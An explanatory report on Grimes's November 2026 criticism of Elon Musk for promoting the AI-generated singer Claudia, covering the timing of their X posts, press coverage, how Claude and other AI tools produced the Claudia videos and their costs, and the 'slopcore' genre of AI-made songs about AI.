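# Grimes's criticism of Elon Musk for promoting the AI-generated singer Claudia

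## What Musk and Grimes wrote on 18 November 2026

In November 2026 the musician Grimes criticised Elon Musk, her former partner, for promoting Claudia, a pop singer who exists only in AI-generated videos. Musk had commented on one of the videos on X, the social network he owns, writing "Super intelligence will hack your limbic system." Grimes answered that his "fixation on fake women" looked like a way of avoiding reality, and she objected to treating an AI as a sexual object. Musk replied with a Claudia song. The argument lasted about nine hours and covered Nietzsche, the birth rate and whether Musk is a kind of king. Within days, news and music sites in several languages had reported on it.

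Musk runs the rocket company SpaceX and the car maker Tesla. The argument took place on X, which he bought as Twitter in 2022 and later renamed. He also has a financial interest in the technology they were arguing about, because xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has been part of SpaceX since February 2026. He has warned for years that people are having too few children, and Grimes used that warning against him later that night.

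Grimes is the stage name of Claire Boucher, a Canadian who makes electronic pop. She is an unlikely critic of an AI singer because she likes AI and has long worked with it. Some people credit Musk with her interest in AI, but Uproxx's *Grimes Is Tired Of Getting 'Endlessly Roasted' Over Elon Musk* quotes a post in which she rejected this. She wrote that she had made art about AI since her first album and had been obsessed with it since she was eight or nine, when she learned about the Butlerian jihad (the revolt against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels).

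Her work in 2026 supports this. Grimes said at a technology conference in Aspen in June that AI can make music but humans must still tell the story, as Herrera (2026) reported in *Grimes says AI can make music*. AI is a main subject of her next album, *Psy Opera*. According to IBTimes UK's *Grimes Reveals Why Elon Musk Won't Feature on Her New Album* (2026), she put AI and technology ahead of songs about Musk on the first part and plans a more personal second part. She also has a role in what the music magazine Billboard called the first AI film to reach cinemas. Inquisitr's *Grimes publicly criticizes Elon Musk for promoting AI influencer Claudia* (2026) reports that she supplies her real voice, while software generates the character's looks and movements. Her objection to Musk's interest in Claudia therefore can't have been that Claudia is artificial.

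Grimes had publicly attacked Musk's businesses before. The Independent's *Grimes calls ex Elon Musk's platform X 'poison' and 'a prison'* describes an earlier X post in which she criticized the platform.

### Dating the posts

News reports give the posts in different orders, and the order matters, because some of Grimes's lines read as retorts to things Musk had not yet written. Fortunately every post on X has a number, and the number encodes the time:

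time = floor(number / 2^22) + 1288834974657

The result is the number of milliseconds since the start of 1970 in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). Dividing by 2^22 (4,194,304) and rounding down removes the last 22 binary digits, which X uses to distinguish posts made in the same millisecond. Adding the constant converts X's count, which starts from a moment in November 2010, to the 1970 starting point that most computers use.

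Take Musk's caption, number 2122866559425384674. Dividing and rounding down gives 506,130,828,720. Adding the constant gives 1,794,965,803,377. The day of 18 November 2026 began, in UTC, at 1,794,960,000,000, so Musk posted 5,803,377 milliseconds into it, or 1 hour, 36 minutes and 43 seconds. In New York it was still 8:36 on the evening of the 17th. (The method passes an easy test. A post by Grimes that carries the date 9 October 2026 has a number that works out to 04:15 UTC on 9 October.)

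Two reports from the day itself supply the numbers. One is Inquisitr's. The other is Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Short Circuits After Grimes Calls Out His Obsession*, written for the technology site Futurism. Between them they link to five posts:

| Time (UTC) | New York time | Post |
|---|---|---|
| 01:36:43 | 8:36 pm, 17 Nov | Musk's "limbic system" caption |
| 08:50:16 | 3:50 am, 18 Nov | Grimes on Musk as an "unelected king" |
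| 08:58:24 | 3:58 am | Grimes on kingship again, and on the birth rate |
| 10:33:21 | 5:33 am | Musk's "Take the White Pill" |
| 10:35:09 | 5:35 am | Musk's refusal to be king |

Neither report links to Grimes's first reply, the one about fake women. She must have posted it in the seven hours between the first two rows, because it answers Musk's caption and the "unelected king" post answers someone who had objected to it. *Grimes reproche à son ex Elon Musk de réduire une chanteuse* (Noude, 2026), a report in the Beninese paper La Nouvelle Tribune, says she reacted straight away. That may be right, but she could also have replied nearly seven hours later.

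### The exchange

In Musk's caption, superintelligence means AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything, and the limbic system is an old name for a group of brain structures linked to emotion, memory and motivation. So he was predicting that AI will influence people through their feelings. He did not write whether he minded. Landymore calls the post a "breathless endorsement", and Grimes seems to have read it that way too, though the same seven words could also be a warning. Endorsement is the more likely reading because Musk's next post, nine hours later, was plainly cheerful.

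Reports differ on what Musk was captioning. Inquisitr says he reposted a Claudia video with a comment, Landymore says he replied to a video already on X, and Noude says only that he shared one. None of them names the song. The difference slightly affects how well the word "promoting" fits, because a repost goes out to Musk's followers as his own post, while a reply appears under someone else's. But he later posted a Claudia video himself, in the morning, which supports Grimes's charge that he was publicly championing the singer in either case.

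Her first reply began, "The fixation on fake women feels like cope." Cope is internet slang for a comforting belief or habit that helps a person avoid something unpleasant. Noude translated it into French as a way of consoling oneself, while InternetUA's *Колишня кохана Ілона Маска звинуватила мільярдера в одержимості "штучними жінками"* (2026), a Ukrainian report that relays the American outlet E! News, translated it as a way of escaping from reality. The slang covers both meanings. In the posts that the press quoted, Grimes did not say what she thought Musk was avoiding.

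But Grimes then declared herself a fan of Claudia, who she wrote "doesn't have a birkin deal". A Birkin is a very expensive Hermès handbag, and the remark seems to mean that Claudia, unlike many human influencers, does not earn a living by showing off luxury goods. (Inquisitr, which calls Claudia an influencer in its headline, omits the Birkin clause from the quotation.) Grimes also wrote that Claudia "isn't a she" but an "alien creature" that carries the whole of ancestral memory.

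Grimes's last complaint was about sex. She wrote that sexualising "a species that cannot have sex" is the very definition of Nietzsche's last man, his term for a humanity that wants only comfort and has stopped striving, and that people could do better than "reducing 'it' to a sex slave". This is a strong accusation to base on Musk's caption, which does not mention sex, women or Claudia's looks. Grimes may have been thinking of his earlier posts about AI-generated women, as the word "fixation" suggests a habit rather than a single remark.

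Grimes brought up kingship in reply to another user, who had told her that most men don't read Nietzsche. She answered at 08:50 that leaders should read him and that Musk has, and she tagged Musk. She called Musk "an unelected king" who could "confront his responsibility to society" if he wanted to, and said she did not know why he chose not to. She wrote that he should rise above this sort of thing and be "the king he used to be", and that if he showed some magnanimity he could earn the Mandate of Heaven, "which currently he has lost".

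The Mandate of Heaven is an idea from ancient Chinese political thought. As Noude explains it, a ruler who governs badly loses the right to rule. People invoked this loss to justify replacing a dynasty. Grimes was granting that Musk has a monarch's power but telling him that he had forfeited his claim to it, which is flattering in a way but also harsh criticism. Landymore treats the whole passage as worship, with Grimes casting her former partner as a god-king, and overlooks that the mandate can be lost.

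Musk holds no elected office and owns the network on which he and Grimes were writing, so voters cannot hold him to account for what he promotes there. That leaves shaming him in public, which Grimes wrote that she planned to do. Inquisitr quotes her as writing, in a post whose time is unknown, that she would "stop saying this in private and say it online".

Eight minutes after the "unelected king" post, Grimes posted a longer one that began, "The best of us are not beholden to the worst of us". She called Musk a king "whether he likes it or not" and said he could be great if he listened to the people. She also addressed the suspicion that, as a former partner, she was jealous of another woman, even a fictional one, writing, "My value is not threatened or denigrated by Claudia". A man who worries "so publicly" about the birth rate, she wrote, should not "publicly advocate for its demise".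 Her reasoning seems to be that men who attach themselves to generated women will have fewer children with real ones, and that Musk in particular ought to see the problem. She offered no evidence that men would have fewer children, but her charge that Musk is inconsistent requires only that he hold both positions in public. In a further reply, also without a known time, she wrote that the whole world could change if Musk respected women in public.

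At 10:33, an hour and three quarters after Grimes first tagged him, Musk posted "Take the White Pill" with the video of WHITEPILL, a Claudia song about AI helping people to live better lives. The press recorded no earlier reply from him. The phrase comes from the film *The Matrix*, whose hero takes a red pill to see the world as it is. Internet users have since added other colours, including a black pill for despair and a white pill for a reason to be hopeful. So Musk was telling Grimes to cheer up about AI, using the singer she had just scolded him over. According to InternetUA, he later added that it was such a cheerful song, though his English wording may have differed a little.

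Musk posted his other answer less than two minutes after the white pill: "I don't want to be king and Starship has the Mandate of Heaven". The joke is that heaven favours Starship, the giant reusable rocket built by his company SpaceX, rather than Musk himself.

The post times show that some published accounts have the order wrong. Landymore and Inquisitr both put the white pill directly after Grimes's first reply and before the talk of kings, which makes it look as though Musk brushed her off with a song and she then escalated. In fact, she had already made her case, including the points about kingship and the birth rate, before he posted either answer. He may well have attached the song to her first reply, as both reports have it; the post number shows only when he wrote, not whom he was answering. Inquisitr also places "Elon is a king whether he likes it or not" after Musk's line about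 not wanting to be king, where it reads as a comeback. She had written it 97 minutes earlier, so only his line could have been a comeback.

According to Noude, Musk did not reply to the substance of Grimes's criticism. That is right about sex and the birth rate, which neither of his timed posts addresses. He did reply about kingship, though only to dismiss the idea. It is harder to say whether the song counts as a reply. It is about AI improving people's lives, which doesn't answer the charge that he is sexualising a machine but is at least relevant to the view that his enthusiasm for Claudia is a symptom of decline.

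### How the press told it, and what came next

Inquisitr and Landymore covered the story the same day, and others followed between the 19th and the 21st, with differing emphases. Landymore ridiculed both Musk and Grimes. His headline describes Musk as obsessed with "AI waifus" (a waifu is a fictional female character whom a fan treats as a romantic partner), and his opening line calls the pair "two clearly AI-infirmed minds". IBTimes UK's *Grimes Exposes Elon Musk's AI Fantasy Obsession* (2026) treated the birth-rate post as central, with Grimes accusing Musk of mixed messages, and described his Starship line as bizarre. In Italy, Spadaro's *Chi è Claudia, la cantante che spopola sui social* (2026) used the row mainly to introduce Claudia. It begins by saying that a star once needed a voice, talent, a good song and some luck, but that software can now make one up from nothing.

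The writers also used different words for Claudia. Spadaro and Noude call her a singer or an artist. Inquisitr and Landymore call her an influencer, which usually implies someone who sells products. *Grimes calls out Elon Musk over endorsement of AI influencer* (Morales, 2026), in the Irish music magazine Hot Press, puts "influencer" in quotation marks. Grimes's joke about the Birkin deal suggests that she would have done the same or avoided the word.

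The most misleading version was in the music site Stereogum. Its article *Grimes Shares AI-Assisted Song* (2026) said Musk was pushing Claudia "essentially as a sex bot". This restates Grimes's accusation as a fact about Musk's conduct, and nothing he is known to have posted about Claudia on the 18th supports it. Grimes's phrase "sex slave" also appeared in headlines at Billboard, Stereogum and La Nouvelle Tribune, where a hurried reader could easily take it for a description of the videos.

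According to Inquisitr, Billboard described both Grimes and Musk as among AI's biggest champions, which the mocking accounts don't mention. That description fits what the two wrote: both like Claudia, but they disagree about what liking Claudia should involve.

On 20 November, two days after the exchange, Grimes released two songs, "Deepseek" and "Killing God With Computers", under the joint title 愛, the Chinese character for love. The first is named after the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek and, in her words, "contains opinions and lyrics from Deepseek". It opens with the line "If I were alive, I'd resent you." Stereogum covered the songs and the argument in one article. The AI character in "Deepseek" resents its listener, whereas the one Musk promoted wants to cheer everybody up. Grimes had already described the song on X on 9 October as the only one on the album to use AI, so she made it well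 before Musk posted his caption. It is therefore better evidence of what she already thought an AI character might sound like than of her response to him.

InternetUA credits WHITEPILL to Claudia and to "anabology", the pseudonym of the person who directs the official Claudia videos. Musk replied with anabology's work, and Grimes said she was a fan of it but objected to what Musk made of it. The accounts by Inquisitr, Landymore, Noude and Stereogum include no comment from anabology on Musk or Grimes.

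## How the Claudia videos are made

anabology has, however, published a detailed account of what Claudia is and how the videos come about. According to claudia.gallery's *Claudia, the character*, a page on the project's own website, Claudia is the singer of ten music videos from September to November 2026, and she is "an AI who looks like a person". That is closer to Grimes's "alien creature" than to most of the headlines. anabology does call her "she", but in the story the woman is only an appearance and there is a machine underneath. (In one film, THE CAKE IS NOT A LIE, the machine has a porcelain face and hangs from cables.)

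The site presents Claudia as an open character and invites visitors to "Use her." It labels the videos fan work about Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, and denies any affiliation with the company. Claudia is not a company mascot, though the similar names might suggest it. Claude does most of the work of making her films.

### From a brief to a finished film

In FABLE, the tenth film, Claudia sits up at night with a pop-up storybook and reads nursery tales that also express fears about AI. According to claudia.gallery's *Fable* (2026), anabology supplied the brief, approved a plan, gave one note on the first version and chose the final song. Claude Fable 5.2 did everything else, largely by writing instructions for other AI models. *Claude Fable 5.2 for Designers* (Zieminski, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, so the film must date from the last three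 weeks of that month.

anabology wrote the brief. Claude turned it into a plan, anabology approved the plan, and Claude then worked through to a complete film without further help. One brief may sound like very little to go on, and usually it is. Karo, MacLellan and colleagues (2026), in *30 Creators Tested What Claude Opus 5.5 Can Do*, had writers give a slightly older Claude model the same vague request for a video and rate the result out of ten. Of the 21 who gave a score, six were satisfied (8 or more), six were disappointed (3 or less), and the median was 6. The organiser concluded that one vague prompt often produces a decent first draft but rarely a finished video, and that people who had already saved instructions and brand material were not really taking the same test as the others. anabology was in their position, with the designs and prompts of nine earlier films to draw on.

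Claude wrote the lyric, in which every line is supposed to work both as a nursery tale and as a piece of that week's AI news. It also described the music as a theatrical soul number with a music box in the chorus. The lyric and description went to Suno, a service that generates complete songs, including the singing. Suno returned fourteen takes over three rounds, and Claude did a poor job of choosing one.

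Claude drew thirteen pictures for the sets in SVG, a format that stores an image as a text file listing shapes, positions and colours. A language model can write such a file like any other code. Zieminski tried the same model on seven design jobs and found it best at anything a grid can describe. The model writes the coordinates without seeing the picture they produce, but showing it one screenshot fixes most of the mistakes. These flat drawings don't look like a film, so GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst, an image generator from OpenAI, rebuilt each one as a paper pop-up and again as a life-size stage set. It also produced the supporting cast and the first and last frames of shots.

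Seedance 2.5, a video generator from the Chinese company ByteDance, turned the stills into moving shots. For each take, Claude supplied a written prompt and reference pictures. Where Claudia sings, it also supplied the lead vocal from the Suno recording so her lips would match the words. Claude cannot generate video itself, so it sent these jobs through Replicate and Higgsfield, two services that let other software use image and video models.

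Claude made one passage without a video model, drawing and animating silhouettes in code in the style of Lotte Reiniger, the German film-maker who animated figures cut from card. Most people who made AI music videos that autumn worked entirely in code, according to *Everything I know about AI regulation I learned from music videos* (Guadamuz, 2026), a law scholar's guide to the scene. Claudia's photographic look is therefore unusual among these videos, and it costs more to produce.

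The last step was editing. Suno songs can be split into stems, which are separate recordings of the voice and the instruments. Claude used the stems to make a table of when each line of the lyrics is sung, then timed the shots to match. FABLE has 49 shots in 4 minutes and 3 seconds, so the average shot lasts about five seconds, or a little under ten beats of the song.

The site's footer lists anabology as the director of all ten films, but FABLE's own credit reads "written, painted and directed by Claude Fable 5.2", followed by Claudia as the singer and then anabology's name with no job attached. FABLE's credit seems more accurate for this film, since Claude made nearly all the decisions about what appears in a shot, while anabology acted more like a producer, who commissions the work and can send it back. Noude and Inquisitr describe Claudia as entirely the creation of AI, which is right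 about the pictures and the voice but leaves out anabology's power to reject the work.

Guadamuz raises the legal question of authorship with another AI video from the same autumn. A crowd and a model wrote the words, a second model generated the vocals, and a third generated every frame with very little direction. He leaves the answer for another post. If the law recognised no human author for Claudia's pictures, there might be no copyright in them, and people could copy them without anabology's permission. But anabology has invited people to use her anyway, so the answer makes little practical difference.

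### Keeping one face

The earlier films relied on Midjourney, another image generator. A series needs the same woman in every shot, but the version of Midjourney that anabology used has no way to carry a character over from one image to the next. If a user asks for a singer with a black bob, it produces a different one each time, because it fills in whatever details the prompt leaves out.

anabology's solution was to put her identity into a fixed piece of text and paste it into every prompt. The text asks for a 28-year-old woman with an angular, grown-up face, pale skin and light freckles. She has a blunt black bob that reaches her jaw, one clay-orange streak in her fringe, a star-shaped hair clip and a thin headset microphone. The streak and the clip probably help a good deal, since a viewer who recognises them will forgive small changes in the nose or chin. There is a shorter text for distant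 shots, because the full description of her face made Midjourney crop in on the face, whatever the prompt asked for.

Much of the prompt's wording was added to fix earlier problems. While making ESCAPE VELOCITY, the first film, anabology found that Midjourney changed Claudia's ethnicity from one shot to the next. Twelve images had to be regenerated, and the prompt now specifies a Caucasian American.

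Her apparent age was harder to control. The prompts for ESCAPE VELOCITY described her as "young". Those for CLODYSSEY and BLISS put her in her mid-twenties, but Midjourney still produced faces that looked teenage. For AIRPLANE MODE, anabology raised her age to the late twenties. After the video model's safety check, which had presumably classified her as a minor, the prompts for the replacement shots put her in her early thirties or at exactly 32. DOWNFORCE was the first film to use the fixed text word for word, and every still for it was screened for her apparent age before any video was made from it. claudia.gallery now advises other users to state her age and never to use the word "young".

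Written descriptions alone still didn't keep Claudia's face consistent. In DON'T LET ME SCROLL, some repaired shots lost her likeness, so the video model was given a cropped portrait from DOWNFORCE. For WHITEPILL, the film Musk posted in reply to Grimes, the references grew to a sheet showing her face from every angle and her dress from four sides. THE CAKE IS NOT A LIE was harder because it turned her into a white porcelain robot with amber eyes, and Midjourney could not keep the likeness from a description. A second image model corrected every chosen frame that showed her face to match design sheets. FABLE uses no Midjourney images, and GPT Image redrew Claudia's design sheet face-on for it.

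This history is some evidence against Landymore's remark that Claudia is "clearly designed to be waifu fodder". Anabology did care about her looks, and styled her like a fashion magazine model in BLISS and AIRPLANE MODE. But the published rules for the character cover her hair, streak, clip, microphone, face, age, colours and photographic style, and none of them concerns romance or sex. They specify a "deadpan, curious" resting face, and many of the corrections were meant to make her look older. Landymore may well be right about how some viewers see her, but he offers no evidence about what anabology intended.

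### The song that Claude could not hear

Claude chose the song for FABLE without hearing any of the fourteen takes. It picked the take labeled S4a in the production record and built the first version around it. That version had 46 shots, ran 3 minutes and 33 seconds, and took 5 hours and 8 minutes to make. After listening, anabology's only note was that it was the wrong song, and according to claudia.gallery, it was the worst of the fourteen.

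anabology went through the takes by ear and chose S4b. This was the twin of the rejected take, because Suno makes songs in pairs from a single request. The two takes therefore had the same lyric and the same description of the style, and they differed only in how the music turned out. Claude could have read the request as closely as it liked without learning which of the two was better.

Claudia's mouth movements matched the rejected vocal, so Claude had to remake all the footage timed to her voice. In a conventional music video, an editor might have saved much of it. The second version reused three shots, none of which shows Claudia. It took 3 hours and 1 minute, or 37% of the total production time, whereas a person could have listened to all fourteen takes in under an hour.

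anabology had no notes on the pictures in either version. That may seem surprising, because Zieminski found that Claude cannot watch motion either and has to judge a video from stills. But stills are enough to check a face or a set, and software can measure from the stems when a line begins. Neither method shows whether a singer sounds any good. anabology's contribution to FABLE was small in hours, but it fell exactly where Claude had nothing to go on.

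### What FABLE cost

The production record gives list prices, meaning the services' published rates before any discount:

| Item | Number | List price | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stills (GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst) | 61 | $7.93 | $0.13 |
| Video takes (Seedance 2.5) | 84 | $202.23 | $2.41 |
| Total | | $210.16 | |

The film runs for 4 minutes and 3 seconds, or 4.05 minutes, so the cost per finished minute is

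$210.16 / 4.05 = $51.89

or about $52. Video accounts for 96% of it. The figure covers both versions, so it includes the footage that anabology's note made useless.

The figure also leaves out several costs. Claude's production of the first version used another 23 video takes from Higgsfield's app, which are not in the $202.23. If they cost the same on average as the others, they would add about $55 and bring the cost to roughly $66 a minute. The stills and the 84 takes account for all of the published total of "about $210", so it includes nothing for Suno or Claude. Claude's share may be considerable, since the two versions took more than eight hours in total. Zieminski found that a drawing by the same model costs cents and that the expense comes from the thinking around it. The total also excludes anabology's own time and the work on nine earlier films that settled what Claudia looks like.

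Guadamuz mentions an animated video in a paper cut-out style, also from that autumn, whose maker spent about $65 on image and video generation. Counting the same expenses, FABLE cost about three times as much. Even if its true cost were several times the published figure, it would be very little for a film with thirteen sets. One person can pay for a Claudia video without a sponsor, which matters for whether she is an influencer.

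### Whether Claudia is an influencer

Inquisitr and Landymore call Claudia an AI influencer, a role that requires an audience on social media and, usually, something to sell. Claudia has an audience. Spadaro describes her videos as hugely popular on social media, and Guadamuz had already noticed in October that anabology's videos were going viral. Evidence that she sells anything is much harder to find.

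Grimes made the same point when she wrote that Claudia "doesn't have a birkin deal". She seems to have been right, since Landymore names no product that Claudia advertises. He says only one thing about her songs, that she "pointedly sings about being an artificial being".

If Claudia is promoting a product, it is most likely Claude. FABLE shares its name with Claude Fable 5.2, takes place on the night of Claudia's release, and credits the model as writer and director, which makes it good publicity for Anthropic. But the site denies any affiliation with the company, and fans often promote things they like without being paid, so any promotion of Claude appears to be voluntary.

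The site claudia.gallery has a shop, but singers and influencers both sell merchandise, so the shop doesn't settle which she is. Guadamuz mentions that the wider scene has attracted memecoins, which are cryptocurrencies based on internet jokes, but doesn't connect them with anabology. The production record for FABLE lists costs but no earnings, so it is unclear whether Claudia makes a profit.

Claudia also lacks the usual influencer's relationship with followers. A typical influencer posts as themselves, often about their daily life, and can then charge brands to reach followers who trust them. The viral post that Guadamuz links to is on anabology's account. People who follow that account are following a director who makes films with Claudia in them.

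The invitation to use Claudia is the strongest reason to doubt that she is an "influencer". A brand that hires an influencer is partly paying for something its competitors can't have. If everybody may use Claudia, anabology has no exclusive rights in her to offer, and a competitor could put her in its own advertisement the next day. *Soundtrack to Our Demise*, a blog post by the managing director of Niche Science & Technology, a British clinical research company, similarly calls her "not a conventional virtual influencer" but an open creative project, and notes that more and more people are making their own Claudia performances. "Singer" is therefore the better word, and Morales was right to put "influencer" in quotation marks.

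Unlike Claudia, the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood is run by a company. According to PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Tilly Norwood Drops Dreadful Music Video*, her creator is Eline van der Velden, who founded the British studio Particle6 and its "AI talent" arm, Xicoia. Van der Velden caused an outcry in Hollywood when she revealed that agents were interested in representing Norwood. Norwood has since released a song, also made with Suno. Hits 105.3's *AI ‘actress’ Tilly Norwood is now a ‘singer’* reports that the song draws on an essay by van der Velden and is about that backlash. The video opens with a notice that 18 real humans made it, and van der Velden acted out Norwood's movements herself, whereas FABLE needed one person and no performer. Van der Velden describes Norwood as a way to test what AI can do creatively, but she also plans an acting career for her and a "Tillyverse" of AI characters.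 A fashion house that wanted Norwood to carry its handbag would have to go to Particle6, but it could make its own picture of Claudia, since the words "Use her" don't rule out advertising.

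## The songs about AI that Claudia belongs to

Claudia's songs are about AI, as are hundreds of others that people made with AI tools in the autumn of 2026. Fans call the genre slopcore, after "slop", the usual insult for careless AI-made material. Guadamuz has also seen it called "doompop" and "Claude-pop". Niche Science & Technology defines slopcore both as a satirical label for low-effort, mass-produced AI content and as a self-aware movement in music and video that examines AI or revels in it. Claudia belongs to the movement, though critics might say the satirical label fits her too.

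### From a chat-server song to a genre

Slopcore began with a song about p(doom), short for "probability of doom", which is a person's estimate of the chance that AI ends in catastrophe. To "up" your p(doom) is to become more pessimistic. There is no agreed definition of doom or deadline for it, so two people with the same p(doom) may fear different things.

"I'm Upping My P(doom)" dates from November 2024. According to Guadamuz, a user called MusicPerson wrote an opening verse and a chorus. Another user, osmarks, put together the full lyric using lines people suggested on the chat server of EleutherAI, a group that does open research on language models. An older Claude model helped a little, and Udio, a song generator similar to Suno, produced the recording.

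The lyric is full of in-jokes. "FOOM" is a sudden, runaway increase in an AI's abilities. The paperclips come from a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips uses up the whole world doing it. A Shoggoth, originally a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories, stands for the strange thing that may lie behind a chatbot's friendly manner. The Chinese room is the philosopher John Searle's argument that a machine could handle symbols perfectly without understanding any of them. Guadamuz compares the lyric to a campfire song for people in AI safety, and warns that anyone who doesn't know the lingo will miss half of it.

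The song then went unused for 22 months. On 9 September 2026 an X user called deckard used Suno to generate a new sung version in a style labelled "Claude-Pop". John Heibel asked Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released that month, to make a video for the new version. He told it to use Clawd, the mascot of Anthropic's coding tool, and to find interesting visuals for each lyric, and left nearly everything else to the model. Claude wrote an animation guide and used it to brief several subagents, which are copies of a model that work on parts of a job at the same time. After two runs it had nine chapters of animation that look hand-drawn but are made entirely of code. In the video, Clawd watches his own p(doom) climb, and in a running joke the person in charge of the off switch is away on holiday.

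Within about two weeks, remaking this video had become a genre. One remake animates the words themselves. Another is a Japanese-style rock cover, with blocky figures playing their band's first gig, and a third is in the style of Christopher Nolan. Their makers already had a song that people liked, so they needed only new pictures or a new arrangement, which a model could supply.

Music videos also suit AI models because they still work when they contain mistakes. *LLM self expression through music videos*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes an earlier attempt to let models devise their own games. A single broken puzzle could stop a game, and fixing it meant giving feedback that pushed the game away from the model's idea. A music video keeps playing through an odd transition or a mumbled line, and viewers used to surreal, low-budget videos tend to take the flaws as style.

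The genre soon grew beyond the one song. On 24 September a YouTube creator called leo posted "AI is a normal technology?", a five-minute video animated by Claude Opus 5.5 with music from Suno. It answers an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI will spread slowly through institutions, as electricity did. leo goes through the economics point by point, including the Solow paradox (computers were widespread for years before their effect appeared in productivity figures) and Baumol's cost disease (work that machines can't speed up becomes relatively more expensive, which holds back the whole economy). Sceptics cite both as reasons that AI will change the economy slowly.

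anabology was early too. Guadamuz links to one of anabology's viral posts, and the post's number puts it at 17:17 UTC on 25 September, sixteen days after deckard's version of the p(doom) song. By late October Claudia was prominent enough that Guadamuz used a picture of her at the top of his history of the genre.

He also mentions SlopHits, a fan-run chart that ranks the videos through head-to-head matchups. It had passed 620 entries when he wrote on 26 October, 47 days after the re-singing. If nearly all of them were new, people were adding about 13 a day. That shows how easy the videos had become to make, but not how many people watched a typical one.

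### Admirers and critics

Guadamuz's defence of these songs is useful because he used to dislike AI music, which he found competent but forgettable, like the music in a lift. In an earlier blog post, *Why AI slop is taking over the world*, he wrote about IngaRose, an AI-generated artist who topped the iTunes charts after going viral on TikTok, and was baffled that anyone liked something so "blandly mediocre". Then in September he found himself watching slopcore videos on a loop. He says this was because the songs are annoyingly catchy and nearly all of them are about AI, the one subject he thinks generative AI is truly qualified to sing about.

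He also thinks they explain policy well. He would rather recommend the joke about the off switch than some of the academic literature on human oversight, and he treats the p(doom) video as a quick overview of the fears behind the European Union's rules for the most powerful AI models. But Guadamuz studies AI law for a living, so he understands the jokes, while a listener who has never heard of a Shoggoth may hear only a catchy tune with puzzling words.

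The managing director of Niche, a clinical research company, works further outside the AI field and also likes the songs. He is interested less in the technology than in what technical people write about now that they can make music. He singles out "Working As Intended" for combining a catchy tune with uncomfortable observations about AI. It isn't one of the ten official films and may be a Claudia performance made by someone else.

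Criticism of AI-made pop predates slopcore. Three weeks before the re-singing, Froio (2026) argued in *The Slop Machine is Taking Down the Pop Machine* that pop music had been "zombified". She wrote that companies build songs purely for profit, using data about what has already worked, and that the songs no longer have any substance. Slopcore does fairly well on substance, whatever one thinks of the singing, because its songs address subjects such as mass unemployment or a missing off switch.

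It does worse on her other points. A song generator learns from existing recordings, so it works fairly literally from what has already succeeded, and a genre that starts with dozens of remakes of one track does little to reduce sameness. Froio also cites the writer Jack Stone's estimate that a musician needs about a million monthly Spotify listeners to earn a typical hourly wage. Musicians trying to reach that number now compete for attention with videos that a model can make in an afternoon. Guadamuz enjoys the songs, but that doesn't resolve this problem.

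McQuaid argues in *The long history of slop in music* that people were copying music and making it worse for decades before AI. If so, AI didn't invent slop, but it can still produce far more of it. The strongest defence of slopcore is probably that its makers chose the insulting name themselves, and that much of what they sing about is the harm AI might do.

### Three Claudia songs

ESCAPE VELOCITY, the first of anabology's films, starts from the fear of being left behind. According to Niche, it explores technological disruption and the emergence of a permanent underclass, then ends with unexpected optimism. "Permanent underclass" is a phrase from online arguments about AI. People who use it fear that anyone without wealth today will never be able to earn it, because AI will do the work. Escape velocity is the speed an object needs to leave a planet for good. The song's title fits both the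 fear and the optimism, because machines might reach that speed and leave people behind, or people might reach it themselves.

The title of the second film, CLODYSSEY, combines "Claude" with Homer's *Odyssey*, and claudia.gallery labels one of its stills of Claudia "siren". In Homer's poem, the Sirens' singing lures passing sailors to their deaths. Odysseus plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast so that he can hear the song and survive. Guadamuz links to CLODYSSEY as an example of a "fun-yet-terrifying" treatment of superpersuasion, the ability of AI to talk people into almost anything.

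The Sirens suit that idea well. Odysseus survives because he arranged beforehand that he couldn't act on their song, not because he judged it wisely when he heard it. People who worry about superpersuasion recommend roughly the same thing, which is to set limits before the persuasion begins. CLODYSSEY is therefore mainly a warning, though an odd one, because an AI delivers it in a song designed to be hard to resist.

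WHITEPILL, the seventh film and the one Musk sent to Grimes, is the most reassuring of the three and shows AI helping people live better lives. In one still, Claudia stands among golden wheat and poppies at the end of a sunny day, with a giant red capsule on one side of her and a dark blue one on the other. These are the pills from *The Matrix*, where the blue one lets the hero return to a comfortable illusion. The white pill of the title is a third choice.

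Claudia is less optimistic than WHITEPILL alone suggests. In FABLE, the film of nursery tales, she closes the book on what claudia.gallery calls "a different ending". That sounds comforting, but the film's tagline, "Be kind to what you make. It's listening," could be either a parent's gentle advice to a child or a threat.

Such videos don't always reassure viewers. In *Um…AI Might be Trying to Tell Us Something*, Sinclair (2026) called a video by Claude Fable "unsettling" and cited an X user who considered it the most ominous video about AI he had ever seen. Sinclair doesn't name the video, and it may not be one of Claudia's. Still, his reaction shows that a video about AI can frighten one viewer while another on the same social network finds such videos cheerful.

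None of the three Claudia films seems to present her sexually. The published still from ESCAPE VELOCITY is a medium close-up of her face, hair and star clip. In WHITEPILL she wears a cream knit top and a white skirt. The Siren in CLODYSSEY comes closest, because many later painters showed the Sirens as naked temptresses and viewers may have that image in mind. But Homer's Sirens tempt Odysseus with knowledge, and the still is another medium close-up, of a freckled woman with a bob. This fits Grimes's complaint, which was about how Musk viewed the videos. He responded with a film in which Claudia is modestly dressed.

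### "SI slopcore" and the caption of 18 November

Musk had noticed Claudia at least six weeks before Grimes complained. On 4 October he commented "SI slopcore" on CLODYSSEY. This is the fans' name for the genre, so he evidently already knew something about it.

"SI" stands for "super intelligence", which had become a political term that week. Open Magazine's *Elon Musk Says SpaceXAI Will Become SpaceXSI After Trump’s AI Renaming Order* (2026) reports that President Trump signed an order on 29 September telling federal departments to write "Super Intelligence" where they had written "Artificial Intelligence". Trump didn't define the term in the order, but asked an official to propose a definition. Musk took up the new name with "No more AI. SI, it's better." On the day of his CLODYSSEY comment, he agreed to rename his AI company, SpaceXAI, to SpaceXSI, according to Reuters' *Musk says he will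 rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026).

May (2026), in *Elon Musk's attempts to rebrand AI slop are hilarious*, thought that renaming could not fix AI's growing reputation problem. Slopcore's fans had taken the opposite approach to the same problem by naming their work after an insult used against it. Musk's comment did both, using a grand term for AI alongside a rude one.

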